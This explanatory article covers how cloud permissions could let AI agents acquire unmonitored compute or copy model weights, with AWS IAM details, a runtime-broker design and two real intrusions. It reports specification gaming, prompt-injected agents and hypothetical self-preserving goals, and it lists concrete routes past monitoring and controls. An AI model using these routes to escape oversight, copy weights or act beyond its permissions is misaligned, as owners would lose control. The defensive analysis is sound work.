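# How cloud permissions let AI agents acquire compute and copy model weights, and how to limit them

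## How a cloud provider decides what an agent may do

Cloud computing means renting machines, disks and storage from a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure. To start a machine or delete a disk, the customer's staff or software send a request to the provider's management interface, and the provider carries it out if the sender has permission. AI agents now do some of this work. In an agent, a language model receives a task in plain words and works through it by calling software tools one after another.

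The same requests can produce two results that an owner would want to prevent, and neither requires a software flaw or a stolen password. An agent with permission to launch machines for a test can launch them for any other purpose, including machines that the owner's sensors, logs or inventory do not cover. An agent with permission to back up disks can copy whatever is on them. If a disk holds a model's weights (the files of learned numbers that define the model), anyone who can read the backup can run the model with suitable software and hardware.

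In this example, a company keeps its test machines and its own language model in one AWS account. Its agent resizes a test cluster, a group of machines that work together, as demand changes, and backs up the cluster's disks. The account also holds a 1 TB file of the model's weights in object storage, and the same weights are on the disks of the machines that serve the model to customers. Nobody has asked the agent to access the weights, but its permissions determine whether it could.

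### Planes, identities and accounts

AWS splits most of its services into a control plane and a data plane. The control plane is the set of management APIs that create, describe, change, delete and list resources. The data plane does the service's main work with resources that already exist. AWS explains in *Control planes and data planes* that the terms come from network routers, where one part moves packets and another sets the rules for moving them. Launching a machine on EC2, the service that rents them out, is a control-plane action. In response to that one call, AWS finds a physical host with room, allocates a network interface, prepares a disk, generates credentials and adds firewall rules. The running machine, the reads and writes on its disk, and the fetching of a file from S3, the object storage service, belong to the data plane.

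So the company's agent works mostly on the control plane. Resizing a machine is a control-plane operation, and so is taking a snapshot, a stored copy of a disk from which new disks can be made. Reading the weight file out of S3 is a data-plane operation. Controls on file reads alone do not protect the weights, because a snapshot of a serving machine's disk captures them without any program opening the file.

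Every call comes from a principal, which is the person, program or agent whose identity is used to make it. Agents usually act through a role, an identity with attached permissions that a principal or a machine takes on for a limited time. When an agent takes on a role, it receives temporary credentials that last from a few minutes to several hours, according to AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM*. AWS cannot revoke these credentials after issuing them. But it checks their permissions at every request, according to its *Permissions for temporary security credentials*, so an owner can stop an agent mid-task by narrowing those permissions.

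Identities and resources live in accounts, and a company with several accounts can group them into an organisation with central rules.

### One call, from request to decision

Suppose the agent asks AWS to change one test machine to a larger type. Identity and Access Management (IAM) is the part of AWS that decides whether to allow this. The request includes the action, the resource and the principal, along with circumstances such as the network address and the time, and data about the machine, such as its tags (key-value labels). AWS authenticates the sender, gathers this information into what AWS's *How IAM works* calls the request context, and checks it against the policies that apply.

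Some policies grant permissions, and others only limit what those policies can grant. Permissions can come from an identity-based policy, which is attached to the role and lists what it may do, or from a resource-based policy, which is attached to something like a storage bucket and lists who may use it. Among the policies that only set limits, a service control policy (SCP) limits what identities in an organisation's member accounts may do, and a resource control policy (RCP) limits who may use the organisation's resources. A permission boundary limits one role or user, and a session policy limits one set of temporary credentials.

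AWS (2025) gives the order of evaluation for a request inside one account:

1. AWS starts from a refusal. The account's root user, the all-powerful identity that comes with the account, is the exception.
2. It searches every applicable policy for a rule that denies the request. One such rule ends the matter.
3. It checks the RCPs and then the SCPs. If either kind exists and contains no matching permission, AWS refuses.
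4. It looks for a grant, first in any resource-based policy and then in the role's own policies.
5. It checks the permission boundary and then the session policy, where they exist. Each must also allow the action.

No resource-based policy applies to the resize, so it follows the general rule that a call succeeds only if the identity's policy and every applicable cap allow it and no rule denies it.

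Resource-based policies can also grant access. Within one account, a grant in either the role's own policy or the resource's policy is normally enough, because AWS takes the union of what the two allow (*Policy evaluation logic*). A bucket policy that admits the agent's role therefore gives it access to the bucket even if the role's own policy never mentions the bucket, and an audit of the role alone will miss that access. Encryption keys and roles have a stricter rule. The key's policy, or the trust policy that lists who may take on the role, must itself allow the principal.

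The caps have a gap too, and it turns on whom the resource-based policy names. If it names the role, the permission boundary and the session policy still limit the grant. If it names an individual user, or one particular session of a role, a boundary or session policy that merely leaves the action out does not stop it. The same holds for a policy that admits everyone and then picks out the role by a condition. An explicit denial still stops the call in all these cases, and so do the organisation's caps, which AWS checks earlier. For a role session and most resources, the result comes to:

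allowed = (((I ∪ R) ∩ B ∩ S) ∪ G) ∩ SCP ∩ RCP, minus everything that any policy explicitly denies

Here, I is what the role's own policies allow, R is what resource-based policies grant to the role, and G is what resource-based policies grant by the direct routes just described. B and S are what the boundary and the session policy allow, and if either policy is missing, it counts as allowing everything. A boundary or session policy protects more strongly when it denies an action by name than when it only leaves the action out of what it allows.

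AWS applies a stricter rule when a request crosses accounts: it evaluates the request once in each account, and both must allow it. AWS's *Cross-account policy evaluation logic* gives the example of Carlos, a developer who tries to save a file to a log bucket in another account. The attempt fails because his role's policy denies him access to every bucket with "log" in its name. He can save the file to the production bucket because both his role's policy and the bucket's policy allow it. Requiring both accounts to allow a request protects a company well against outsiders trying to get in, because the company would have to grant them access. It protects much less against copies being sent out, because the owner of the receiving account can be expected to consent, so only the company's own policies are likely to block the transfer.

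### Why infrastructure agents hold broad credentials

These controls can confine an agent tightly, but in practice agents tend to get broad permissions, partly because they inherit them from people. A coding assistant on a developer's computer uses whatever credentials the developer configures. According to the AWS security blog post *Secure AI agent access patterns to AWS resources using Model Context Protocol* (April 2026), developers often give it their own administrator role, a shared development role or even a production role. Those roles are broad because they were meant for people who would use their own judgement.

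Owners also grant agents broad permissions because nobody can list in advance the calls an agent will make, and this problem is harder to fix than the first. Someone can read an ordinary program's code and permit only the calls it makes, but an agent has no fixed code to read. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a browser agent that must comment on one numbered issue in a software project. The narrowest adequate policy covers only that issue's page and its comment box, but nobody can write it until the task arrives, and the next task will need a different one. The same is true of an infrastructure agent whose job is to "keep the test cluster healthy", so its owner grants permissions for everything it might have to do.

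Agents also accumulate permissions. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* lists a common failing in which an agent gets an access-denied error and someone widens its role to clear the error, without asking whether the agent should have attempted the call.

The company's agent has been through all three. It began with a developer's role, and its permissions now look like this in plain words:

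| The agent may | Why it holds the permission |
|---|---|
| List and describe every machine, disk, snapshot and bucket in the account | To find the test cluster |
| Launch, resize, stop and delete machines of any type | To resize the cluster |
| Give an existing role to a machine it launches | Cluster machines need a role to fetch test data |
| Create disks and snapshots, copy snapshots, and share them with other accounts | Backups; the sharing came with a general backup permission |
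| Read and write files in every bucket | The cluster keeps its settings in one of them |
| Use the account's encryption keys | The cluster's disks are encrypted |
| Add, change and remove tags | To label backups |
| Start managed machine-learning jobs and create serverless functions (small programs that run without a machine for the customer to manage) | Left over from the developer's role |

The agent has no permission to change identities, roles or policies. Most of the permissions in the table are relevant to its job, but none is limited to the test cluster. Two of them give access to the model weights, one through the file in storage and the other through the disks of the serving machines.

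The first principle in AWS's April post is "Assume all granted permissions could be used". AWS argues that reviewing an agent's code shows which tools it has, but not which ones it will call or on what. An agent can also make thousands of calls in seconds, so a mistake may be complete before anyone notices it. The owner should therefore set permissions according to how much damage the agent could do outside its intended use. The company's agent is meant to resize a cluster, but by this test it should be judged as one that can copy the weights and share them with another account.

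A small experiment gives the advice some support. In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) gave an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 five tools and ran it ten times in each of four scenarios without safeguards. In the scenario that needed only file reading and writing, the agent used the far more powerful command shell in 40% of runs. In a second scenario, it followed instructions planted in project files in 90% of runs. In the other two, which involved secrets in the agent's environment and scripts that sent secrets out, every run ended in unsafe behaviour. With ten runs per scenario, one model and set-ups built to show the problem, the experiment is weak evidence of how often this happens in real deployments. The 40% result is still informative, because in that scenario access to the unneeded shell was enough to lead the agent to use it.

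An agent given only the permissions it certainly needs will fail when a task requires one its owner did not foresee, and Goel concedes that an agent's authority is hard to restrict without breaking its function. AWS accepts agents with write and delete permissions but asks owners to tie those permissions to particular resources. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, is stricter and advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to grant them broad access. By that standard, the company should not run this agent in the account that holds its weights. Moving the weights to a separate account would help a good deal, because the agent could then read them only if that account also granted it access.

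### Four causes of misuse

An agent might use a permission against its owner's wishes for four quite different reasons.

The agent might simply be wrong. AWS gives the examples of an agent that deletes production data after mistaking it for temporary files, and one that analyses storage costs and wrongly concludes that actively used data is unused. The company's agent could mistake a serving machine's disk for a test disk and store a copy of the weights with the routine backups.

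An agent might follow instructions that someone else has injected. Agents read web pages, log files and documentation as they work, and an attacker can redirect them by planting text there or by compromising a tool they use. The attacker then uses the agent's permissions without having been granted them. An attacker can also make an agent serve their purposes by placing a backdoor in the model before deployment.

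The third cause is what researchers call specification gaming, in which an agent pursues its assigned task by means that nobody intended. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require reboots. In August 2026 the Directorate pointed to a reported incident of this kind, in which an agent removed another customer from a waiting list to get what its user wanted, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions*. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not undo it.

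Last, the agent might have goals that neither its owner nor an attacker gave it. An agent that aimed to keep itself running would benefit from spare machines and a copy of its weights. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, groups misaligned objectives with specification gaming as threats from models that nobody has compromised. It gives no example of misaligned objectives.

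These causes call for different remedies inside the model. Better training, for example, might reduce errors but do nothing about a hidden goal. Permission limits work the same way whatever the cause. AWS evaluates a request by its action, resource, principal and circumstances, which don't include motive, so it denies a forbidden request whether the agent is confused or scheming. Permission limits are also more reliable than any safeguard inside the model. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* argues that a language model reasons by probability and cannot reliably enforce a rule, and that injected prompts can override its instructions, whereas manipulating the model cannot bypass a fixed control outside it. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a guard that correctly refuses 99% of the time still leaves an attacker the other 1%. Limits on the role also apply however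 the agent calls AWS, whether through an approved tool or a shell command.

An error gets through a gap in the limits only by chance, but an attacker, or an agent with a goal that the limits obstruct, may search for gaps such as the direct grants described above. No limit helps when the policy already allows the action. Under the company's current permissions, AWS will approve a snapshot of a serving machine's disk just as it approves a snapshot of a test disk, because the agent's policy doesn't distinguish between them.

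## Launching machines, and the authority a new machine carries

The company's agent has to launch machines because the test cluster grows as well as shrinks. On EC2 this takes one control-plane call. AWS's *RunInstances* lists dozens of parameters, but nearly all are optional apart from the number of machines and the disk image. One call can request hundreds of machines. AWS recommends splitting a request for 500 into five requests for 100, but only because the machines start faster that way.

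### The choices in a launch

Six of the choices decide what the machine can do and whether the owner can see it doing it.

| Choice | What it settles | Bearing on monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Machine type | Processors, memory and AI accelerators | None directly, though an unusual type shows up in the bill |
| Region | Which of AWS's geographical areas hosts the machine | Owners often set up logs and inventories only in the regions they use |
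| Disk image | The operating system and installed software | The owner's sensor is missing unless the image contains it or something installs it later |
| Network | The subnet (a section of the account's private network) and the firewall rules | Traffic logs and filters cover particular networks |
| Startup script | The first commands the machine runs | The script has full control of the machine, including any sensor on it |
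| Role | What programs on the machine may ask AWS to do | AWS logs their calls under the machine's role, not the agent's |

A machine becomes unmonitored when one of these choices puts it outside the owner's coverage, so the owner cannot see which programs run on it, what they read or where they send the data. EC2 still lists the machine, AWS still bills for it, and CloudTrail, AWS's log of management calls, can still hold a record of the launch.

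This can happen by accident. If a launch request names no subnet, AWS picks one from the account's default network, and if it names no firewall rules, AWS applies the default ones. An agent that omits the subnet can therefore put a test machine on a network the company has never monitored. Deleting the default network in each region prevents this mistake, because AWS then requires the caller to name a subnet.

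The owner can also use a policy to fix most of the launch settings. AWS's *Control Amazon EC2 launch template usage in Auto Scaling groups* includes a sample policy that limits launches to one named image, one subnet, one set of firewall rules and two small machine types. A policy like that would suit the company's cluster much better than its present permission to launch any type. If the approved image contains the sensor and the approved subnet keeps traffic logs, a machine launched in the ordinary way will at least be monitored from the start.

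### Why the permission covers every purpose

Even a tight launch policy does not control what the machine is used for, because a launch request has no field for purpose and AWS does not interpret the startup script. AWS's *Run commands when you launch an EC2 instance with user data input* calls the script "opaque data", which the machine must interpret. On Linux, the machine runs the script as root, the user with unlimited rights on that machine, and by default only at the first boot.

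The script cannot exceed 16 KB, but this does little to limit what it can do, because it can download other software. AWS's example installs a web server, a database and a programming language in only a few lines. A reviewer who reads the script can therefore learn how the machine started, but not everything it ran afterwards.

Two launch requests can match in every field AWS checks, even if one machine runs the company's tests and the other does any other job its type, image and network can support. The owner can still make other jobs impractical by restricting the machine's type and network. A small machine without accelerators will not run a large language model at a useful speed, and a machine in a subnet with no internet route has trouble fetching software or serving anybody outside.

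AWS uses one action, ModifyInstanceAttribute, both to change a stopped machine's type and to replace its startup script. An owner who grants that action so that an agent can resize machines also lets the agent replace their startup scripts, unless the policy separates the two changes by attribute.

### How a machine gets its own credentials

A new machine can also call AWS itself. If the launch request names an instance profile, which is a container for a role, programs on the machine can get that role's temporary credentials from a metadata service without anyone logging in or storing a password. AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata* explains that AWS automatically supplies new credentials at least five minutes before the old ones expire.

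These credentials belong to the machine's role. When a startup script written by the agent calls AWS, AWS evaluates the call using that role's permissions. The agent's own permission boundary and session policy do not apply to these calls, so restricting an agent with a session policy does not restrict the machines it launches.

To launch a machine with a role attached, an AWS principal needs permission to launch the machine and a second permission, iam:PassRole, to pass that role. AWS illustrates the danger of granting PassRole with the example of Alice, a user who is not allowed to perform any action on S3. If she can pass a role with S3 permissions to a service, the service can perform those actions on her behalf. PassRole does not compare the role's permissions with Alice's, so the administrator has to do that before granting it.

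The company's agent can give a new machine any existing role in the account whose trust policy lets EC2 assume it. The agent has no permission to change identities or policies, but if an administrator once created a role with that permission for a maintenance machine, the agent could launch a machine with that role. The serving machines' role is also a risk. Those machines have to load the weights, so their role can probably read them, and a machine the agent launched with that role could read them too.

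To prevent this, the company can create a role for cluster machines with permission only to read the test data, allow the agent to pass only that role, and add a condition that only EC2 may receive it. In most cases, AWS advises against granting PassRole on all roles because of the risk of "unintended privilege escalation". A policy can instead permit every role whose name begins with a given prefix, as some AWS examples do, but then anyone who creates a role with that prefix, or adds permissions to one, can also expand the permissions the agent can pass. AWS warns against selecting the permitted roles by tag because this does not work reliably.

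CloudTrail contains no PassRole event because PassRole is a permission that AWS checks during another call. Investigators can find which role a machine received in the event for the call that created or changed the machine.

Google Cloud has a similar division. Its machines use service accounts, which are identities for software, and a principal needs the iam.serviceAccounts.actAs permission to attach one to a machine. According to Google Cloud's *Attach service accounts to resources*, the predefined Service Account User role includes this permission. An administrator can grant that role on one service account or on a whole project, but a project-wide grant has the same fault as allowing PassRole on every role. On Azure, the corresponding permission lets a principal assign a managed identity to a machine.

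Google Cloud warns that the default service account for its machines automatically receives the Editor role, which Google calls highly permissive and does not recommend for production. Some Google Cloud services also used to skip the actAs check. In the managed version of Airflow, a workflow scheduler, users could attach any service account in the project without permission to act as it. Google now requires the check, except in some organisations whose users had come to depend on the old behaviour. Administrators there have to turn the check on through an organisation policy.

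### The machine after the session ends

The agent's session lasts minutes or hours, but a machine it launches runs until someone stops or deletes it, and AWS keeps renewing the machine's credentials for as long as it has a role. Narrowing the agent's permissions will stop the agent in the middle of a task, as described earlier, but the machines it has already launched will keep running. A launch request can also turn on termination protection, which blocks deletion until someone turns it off. This setting is off by default, and owners use it to protect production machines from accidental deletion.

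A response to a misbehaving agent therefore has to cover its machines and their roles. The owner can cut off the machines' access to AWS in the same way, by narrowing the policies of their role. This is easy only if the machines have their own role, because narrowing one they share with the production servers will break production. A machine without its role still has its processors, its disk and whatever network access it had, so the owner also needs to stop the machine.

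### Launches through other services

Several AWS services launch machines on a customer's behalf. When they do, AWS does not always check the permissions of the person or agent who set the new machine's configuration.

A scaling group is the most common case, and a likely way for the company to run its cluster. The group keeps a set number of machines running and takes their settings from a launch template, a stored set of launch options with numbered versions. When a principal creates or updates the group, the Auto Scaling service makes a dry-run launch call, which starts nothing but tests whether the principal has permission to launch the machines and pass the role. The service makes later launches under its service-linked role and doesn't check the principal's permissions again.

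This works well when the group uses a fixed version of the template. But a group can also follow the latest or default version, and then the next machine will use the new settings even though AWS tested the old ones. AWS acknowledges that someone who can update the template could then give a machine a role without having the PassRole permission. AWS's *Use Amazon EC2 launch templates to control launching Amazon EC2 instances* (2025) gives the same warning for EC2 Fleet and Spot Fleet, two services that launch machines in bulk. A company that limits its agent to passing one harmless role could undo that limit by letting the agent edit templates for convenience.

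AWS provides a condition that lets owners require a numbered template version whenever someone creates or updates a scaling group. The condition doesn't affect groups that already follow the latest version. For those, the owner has to restrict who may create template versions or change the default. Limiting that permission to a few administrators also matters, according to AWS, because a policy cannot control which resources someone writes into a template.

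Limits on machine type are weaker here too. A caller can override a template's settings, and one option lets AWS choose the type from a description of the processors and memory required. Because of this option, AWS concedes that it cannot fully stop someone allowed to launch from a template from launching other types. The sample policy with two small types is still worth having, but it needs a quota as well.

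Infrastructure as code can also launch machines. A text file describes a set of resources, and AWS's CloudFormation service creates them together as a stack. If the stack has no service role, the caller needs permissions for the resources, according to AWS's *Forward access sessions (FAS) requests and permission evaluation*. If it has one, CloudFormation uses that role for every operation on the stack, no matter who requests it. AWS's *CloudFormation service role* warns that anyone who can operate the stack can use the role, even without the PassRole permission. The owner can replace the service role on an existing stack with a weaker one but cannot remove it.

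AWS also recommends service roles as a safety measure. In AWS's *Configuring least-privilege permissions to use CloudFormation*, staff have no direct permission to create resources and must go through CloudFormation, which lets the company standardise what they create. Whether a service role confines an agent depends on who controls the text file. An agent that may only change the number of machines in a reviewed file is more confined than one that calls EC2 directly, but if it may submit its own file, it has, in practice, all the powers of the service role. AWS's *Service roles for CloudFormation* shows how to restrict a principal to one such role, which helps only if that role has narrow permissions.

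Indirect launches are also harder to trace. AWS can attach a source identity to a session, a name that stays with a person or agent as they move between roles. But according to AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles*, CloudTrail does not capture this name when a service or a service-linked role acts for them. The launch record will point to the scaling service, so an investigator has to find the earlier template change to learn who caused the launch. Managed machine-learning jobs and serverless functions also run code under a role that their creator passes to them.

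### Deciding after the resource arrives

All the checks so far take place before the machine exists, or when someone sets up the group that will launch it. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, argue that the owner needs a further decision once the resource has arrived. Permission to buy or create something does not settle what the thing may then do. Their design puts a broker, a trusted program, between the agent and the provider, and divides an acquisition into six steps:

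1. Propose: the agent asks for a resource, and the broker checks the request against the limits of the task.
2. Reserve: the broker sets aside the money or other allowance that the request will use.
3. Dispatch: it sends the order, with a key that ties the result to this request, so that a retry doesn't count as a new purchase.
4. Quarantine: it holds whatever the provider returns and gives the agent no usable access.
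5. Resolve: it asks the provider what the resource actually is, including its role, network access and storage. Where a necessary fact is missing, it must assume a justified worst case or refuse.
6. Activate: it decides whether the agent may use the resource, given what the resource can really do and what the task already holds.

After activation, the agent gets a handle instead of the credential. The handle is a reference that works only through the broker, and each later use needs a new single-use permit.

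Without its bookkeeping, the rule for activating a resource *x* is:

P(x) ⊆ M and Safe(A ∪ {x})

P(x) is the set of things that *x* can actually do, M is the most that the request allowed, and A is the set of resources already active. The second condition covers combinations of resources. For example, a task might be allowed to read sensitive data or to publish to the outside world, but not both, and checking each resource separately can't enforce that. Zhu and Wang require Safe to stay true when resources are taken away, so shutting a resource down never counts as a breach.

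The paper's main example is a task that may spend 20 dollars on one isolated, read-only machine. The agent orders exactly that, and the transaction passes every check: the price is within budget, the agent may call the provider, the order matches its authorisation and the receipt is valid. But the provider returns an administrator credential with access to external networks, which the agent should not have.

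Any monitor that receives only the transaction record *z* must return the same result for two resources with the same record. If one resource is acceptable and the other is not, the monitor will be wrong about one of them. A budget does not solve this problem. An agent might enrol four free workers under four aliases when the task permits one, and spend nothing. Or it might get a refund for a purchase whose credential still works, then buy again, ending up with two credentials while paying for only one.

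Zhu and Wang state an exception to the argument. The owner can decide in advance if the provider guarantees an acceptable upper limit on what can come back. AWS gets fairly close to this when the launch policy fixes the image and subnet and PassRole covers a single narrow role. For the company's cluster, those controls would accomplish much of what the last three steps do. Inspection would still catch problems that a launch policy does not check for, such as a role that somebody has widened since the owner approved it.

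For their main test, Zhu and Wang wrote 60 sequences of events covering five kinds of resource: paid services, API quotas, computing environments, credentials and child agents. Their implementation accepted all 20 harmless sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones, 25 at activation, five at delivery and ten at the moment of use. A separately written checker gave the same results on all 60. Six simpler checks, each using only part of the evidence, such as the price or the scope of an access token, accepted every sequence, because the test cases were built to satisfy them. The perfect scores are good evidence that the program follows its rules, but they don't show how often the rules would catch a real agent, since the same people chose the rules and the attacks on them.

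The second test used containers, which are real but small resources. A container is an isolated software environment that Docker creates and starts on a local computer. Zhu and Wang ran nine cases through client components from each of two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Two of the 18 cases were harmless, and both finished. In the other 16, no unauthorised request to start a container reached Docker. Six of these failed before Docker created a container, for instance because the request came from an unregistered tool. Eight failed after Docker created the container but before it started, for reasons such as a missing permit or a configuration change after inspection. The last two tried to reuse a certificate that had already authorised one start. Docker created 12 containers in total and started four, one in each harmless case and one for the legitimate first use of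 the certificate in each reuse case.

No language model chose any of these calls, and the test launched nothing in a cloud. The lack of a cloud test matters because Docker can create a container without starting it, which gives the broker time to inspect it, while EC2's RunInstances creates and starts a machine in one call, and the startup script runs at the first boot. Zhu and Wang suggest that a broker for cloud machines should create them disabled, create them without network access, or keep access to them behind a gateway. On EC2, the broker can use only the last two options.

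All of the design's guarantees depend on every acquisition, and every protected use of what the agent acquires, going through the broker. Zhu and Wang exclude general shell commands, direct network access and direct connections to the container system from their claim. Those are ordinary tools for an infrastructure agent, and in Goel's experiment an agent often used a shell that its task did not require. If the company installed the broker but left the agent's role unchanged, the agent could bypass the broker with one direct call to AWS.

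The company can make the assumption true only with cloud permissions, so the design still needs a careful permission policy. The company would take the launch and PassRole permissions away from the agent and give them to a role that only the broker can use, so that AWS rejects any direct launch by the agent. It would also have to remove the agent's permissions to edit templates, create stacks or launch machines indirectly in any other way, since any one of these would let the agent bypass the broker.

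The machine's own credentials are harder for the broker to control. Programs on an EC2 machine get them from the metadata service and call AWS directly, so the broker cannot require a permit for those calls. Zhu and Wang accept that their guarantee does not cover uses that bypass the broker. To keep the guarantee, the company would have to launch machines without a role and send their AWS calls through a gateway, which is a lot of engineering for a test cluster. A simpler arrangement keeps the order of the steps but gives up control over later use. The broker launches the machine without a role on a closed network, inspects it, and only then attaches the narrow cluster role and opens the connections that the tests need.

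## Managed machine-learning and serverless services as compute

Even if the company adopts the broker and removes all the agent's permissions to launch EC2 machines, directly or through templates and stacks, the agent can still run code in the account through its remaining permissions for managed machine-learning jobs and serverless functions. Both run the caller's code on a machine that AWS supplies. AWS checks a request for a training job against the permissions for SageMaker, its machine-learning service, so a rule against EC2's launch action doesn't block it.

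The owner also sees less of these machines because the provider runs them. The owner usually cannot install a sensor on them, and an inventory built from EC2's list of machines leaves them out. A managed job therefore goes unmonitored unless the owner collects the service's own logs and lists.

### What each service runs, and under which identity

SageMaker alone has dozens of create actions, according to AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon SageMaker*. Most of those that run code also require iam:PassRole, because the code gets its own role. The table compares SageMaker with four other AWS services and Google's Vertex AI. Vertex AI became part of the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform in April 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

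| Service | What starts the work | Identity the code runs under | Machine and limits | Where the owner can find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SageMaker training and processing jobs | CreateTrainingJob or CreateProcessingJob, with PassRole | The execution role named in the request | The machine type in the request; a policy can also limit running time | SageMaker's list of jobs |
| SageMaker notebooks (machines for interactive programming) | CreateNotebookInstance, with PassRole | The notebook's execution role | An EC2 machine of the type in the request | SageMaker's list of notebooks |
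| Lambda (serverless functions) | Creating a function, with PassRole, or UpdateFunctionCode on an existing one | The function's execution role | A time limit, three seconds by default, which UpdateFunctionConfiguration can raise | Lambda's list of functions and their saved versions |
| Fargate (containers) | Creating a service in ECS, AWS's container manager | The role in the container's task definition | Processors and memory set for each container; a quota on virtual processors in each region | ECS's lists of clusters and services |
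| CodeBuild (compiling and testing software) | Creating a project and starting a build | The project's service role | A build machine of a chosen size; up to eight hours a build in 2023 | CodeBuild's list of projects, and the build logs if the project keeps them |
| AgentCore (running AI agents) | A create action, with PassRole | The role attached at creation | A microVM, which is a small isolated virtual machine | CloudTrail, by default, for creation |
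| Vertex AI custom jobs | aiplatform.customJobs.create | A service account, or by default an identity that Google manages | A machine in a project that Google manages | Vertex AI's list of jobs |

SageMaker is the most concerning service for running a large model because the caller chooses the machine type, which determines whether the job gets accelerators. A training job also reads its inputs from storage and saves its results to an S3 location that the caller specifies. AWS's *How to use SageMaker AI execution roles* explains that SageMaker uses the execution role for this storage access. If that role can read the model weights, a job can copy them into any bucket the role can write to, even if the agent's own role has no storage permissions.

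Execution roles tend to have broad permissions. When someone creates one in the AWS console, AWS automatically attaches a managed policy called AmazonSageMakerFullAccess, which AWS describes as fairly broad. The policy lets a job list every bucket in the account and create new ones. The job can read and write files only if the bucket or file name contains "sagemaker" or "aws-glue". Whether a job with the default role can read the company's weights may therefore depend on the bucket or file name.

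PassRole protects less here than on EC2 because it restricts attaching a role but not using one that is already attached. AWS requires PassRole to register a model in SageMaker, but does not list it as a requirement for starting a batch job with that model or for creating an endpoint (a server that answers requests) from a stored configuration. On Lambda, new code uploaded to an existing function runs under the role the function already has. An agent without PassRole could therefore still run code under a powerful role through either service.

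The services can also start one another. AWS's *Permissions* has a sample policy that lets a notebook's role start processing, training and tuning jobs and pass them a different role, so an agent that can use the notebook can run jobs it could not start directly. For AWS Batch, which queues large jobs, AWS publishes a policy for managing SageMaker resources that grants every Batch action and permission to pass any role to SageMaker, but no SageMaker actions. An auditor who searched the agent's role for SageMaker actions would miss this policy.

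Google's Cloud Run runs containers and Azure Machine Learning runs training jobs. Both also put a customer's code on the provider's machines, so a rule about virtual machines does not cover them either. Before an agent gets access to them, the owner should find out the facts in the table for both. For every service, the owner should also check which GPUs it currently offers and the quota in each region the account can use, since a quota on EC2 machines does not limit other services.

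### Calling a hosted model

Providers also sell access to models that they run themselves, as AWS does through Bedrock. A caller sends a prompt to a model such as Claude or Llama and gets an answer, without choosing a machine or supplying code. The caller cannot access the weights of the provider's models.

An owner should treat access to hosted models as a different power from running code. An agent with only this access cannot run a copy of the company's own weights or leave a program running, but it can spend a lot of money and get help from a model that the company has neither chosen nor monitored. The owner needs separate rules for hosted models and training jobs, because restricting machine types does not limit the use of hosted models.

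Amazon Bedrock AgentCore runs customers' code, including code that an agent writes as it works. Although it shares Bedrock's name, its permissions have their own prefix, bedrock-agentcore. According to Elastic's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Resource Created with IAM Execution Role*, CloudTrail records the creation of an AgentCore resource by default, but starting and invoking it are data-plane events. An owner who keeps only the default log may therefore know that a code interpreter exists but not when anyone used it.

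### AMBERSQUID: mining across many services

Criminals were using this breadth before AI agents managed infrastructure. *AWS's Hidden Threat* (Brucato, 2023) describes AMBERSQUID, an operation that mined cryptocurrency at the expense of AWS customers. Brucato's employer, the cloud security company Sysdig, found it while analysing more than 1.7 million container images on Docker Hub, a public library of packaged software. The operation's image raised no alarm when Sysdig scanned its files, and Sysdig learned its purpose only by running it.

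The scripts needed a victim's AWS credentials with enough power to create roles. They then started miners through many services at once:

- Amplify, which hosts web applications, ran them while it was supposedly building an application.
- CodeBuild ran them as builds, with the time limit set to eight hours.
- Fargate ran them in containers. The script looked up the region's quota and asked for 30 containers or six accordingly.
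- SageMaker notebooks ran them from a startup script.
- EC2 ran them on machines from scaling groups, and on machines that AWS's Image Builder started in order to prepare disk images.

Brucato points out that spreading the miners across services let the operation avoid asking AWS to approve more resources, which it would have had to do if it had launched large numbers of EC2 machines. Spreading them out also slowed the clean-up, because a victim had to find and stop the miners in each service.

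Brucato simulated the operation's cost at $2,244 a day, of which the scaling groups account for $307. Blocking only those groups would have prevented about a seventh of that loss. The simulation rests on assumptions about regions and scale, and Brucato says the operation could cost victims more than $10,000 a day. The wallets he could examine had received about $18,000 in total.

AMBERSQUID is good evidence that an account's spare computing power is spread across services few owners watch. It is weaker evidence that this computing power could run large models, because the machine types in Brucato's cost table have no accelerators, which some kinds of mining barely need. The details also date from 2023, and AWS's limits may have changed since.

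### The intrusion of November 2025

Brucato and Clark (2026), in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, describe a later intrusion that gave the attacker access to both hosted models and a GPU machine. Sysdig observed the attack in a customer's AWS environment on 28 November 2025. The attacker was a person who appears to have used language models throughout.

The attacker found working credentials in a public storage bucket. They belonged to a user that the company had probably created to automate Bedrock tasks. That user could read most of the account, change Lambda functions and make limited use of Bedrock. Brucato and Clark do not mention any permission to launch machines. The attacker first tried to assume roles with administrative-sounding names, but failed.

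One existing function, however, ran under an administrator's role. The attacker replaced its code, and the third version created new credentials for an administrator eight minutes after the theft. Restricting PassRole would not have stopped this step, because the role was already attached to the function.

With administrator rights, the attacker spread across 19 identities, collected secrets and internal data, and then called nine hosted models, including several versions of Claude. The account did not log the content of model calls.

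The attacker then turned to EC2 and tried five times to launch a p5.48xlarge, a large GPU machine, but each time AWS reported insufficient capacity. The attacker did manage to launch a smaller GPU type, at $32.77 an hour, but shut it down after five minutes for reasons that Brucato and Clark could not establish. A script left in the victim's storage would have set up such a machine for training a model and provided access that did not depend on AWS credentials, so revoking the stolen credentials would not have removed that access.

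The larger machine failed to launch because AWS had none available, not because a permission rule or quota blocked it. Brucato and Clark recommend a service control policy (SCP) that lists the approved machine types. Such a policy would have blocked both launches, because the account belonged to an organisation and an SCP limits even administrators in a member account.

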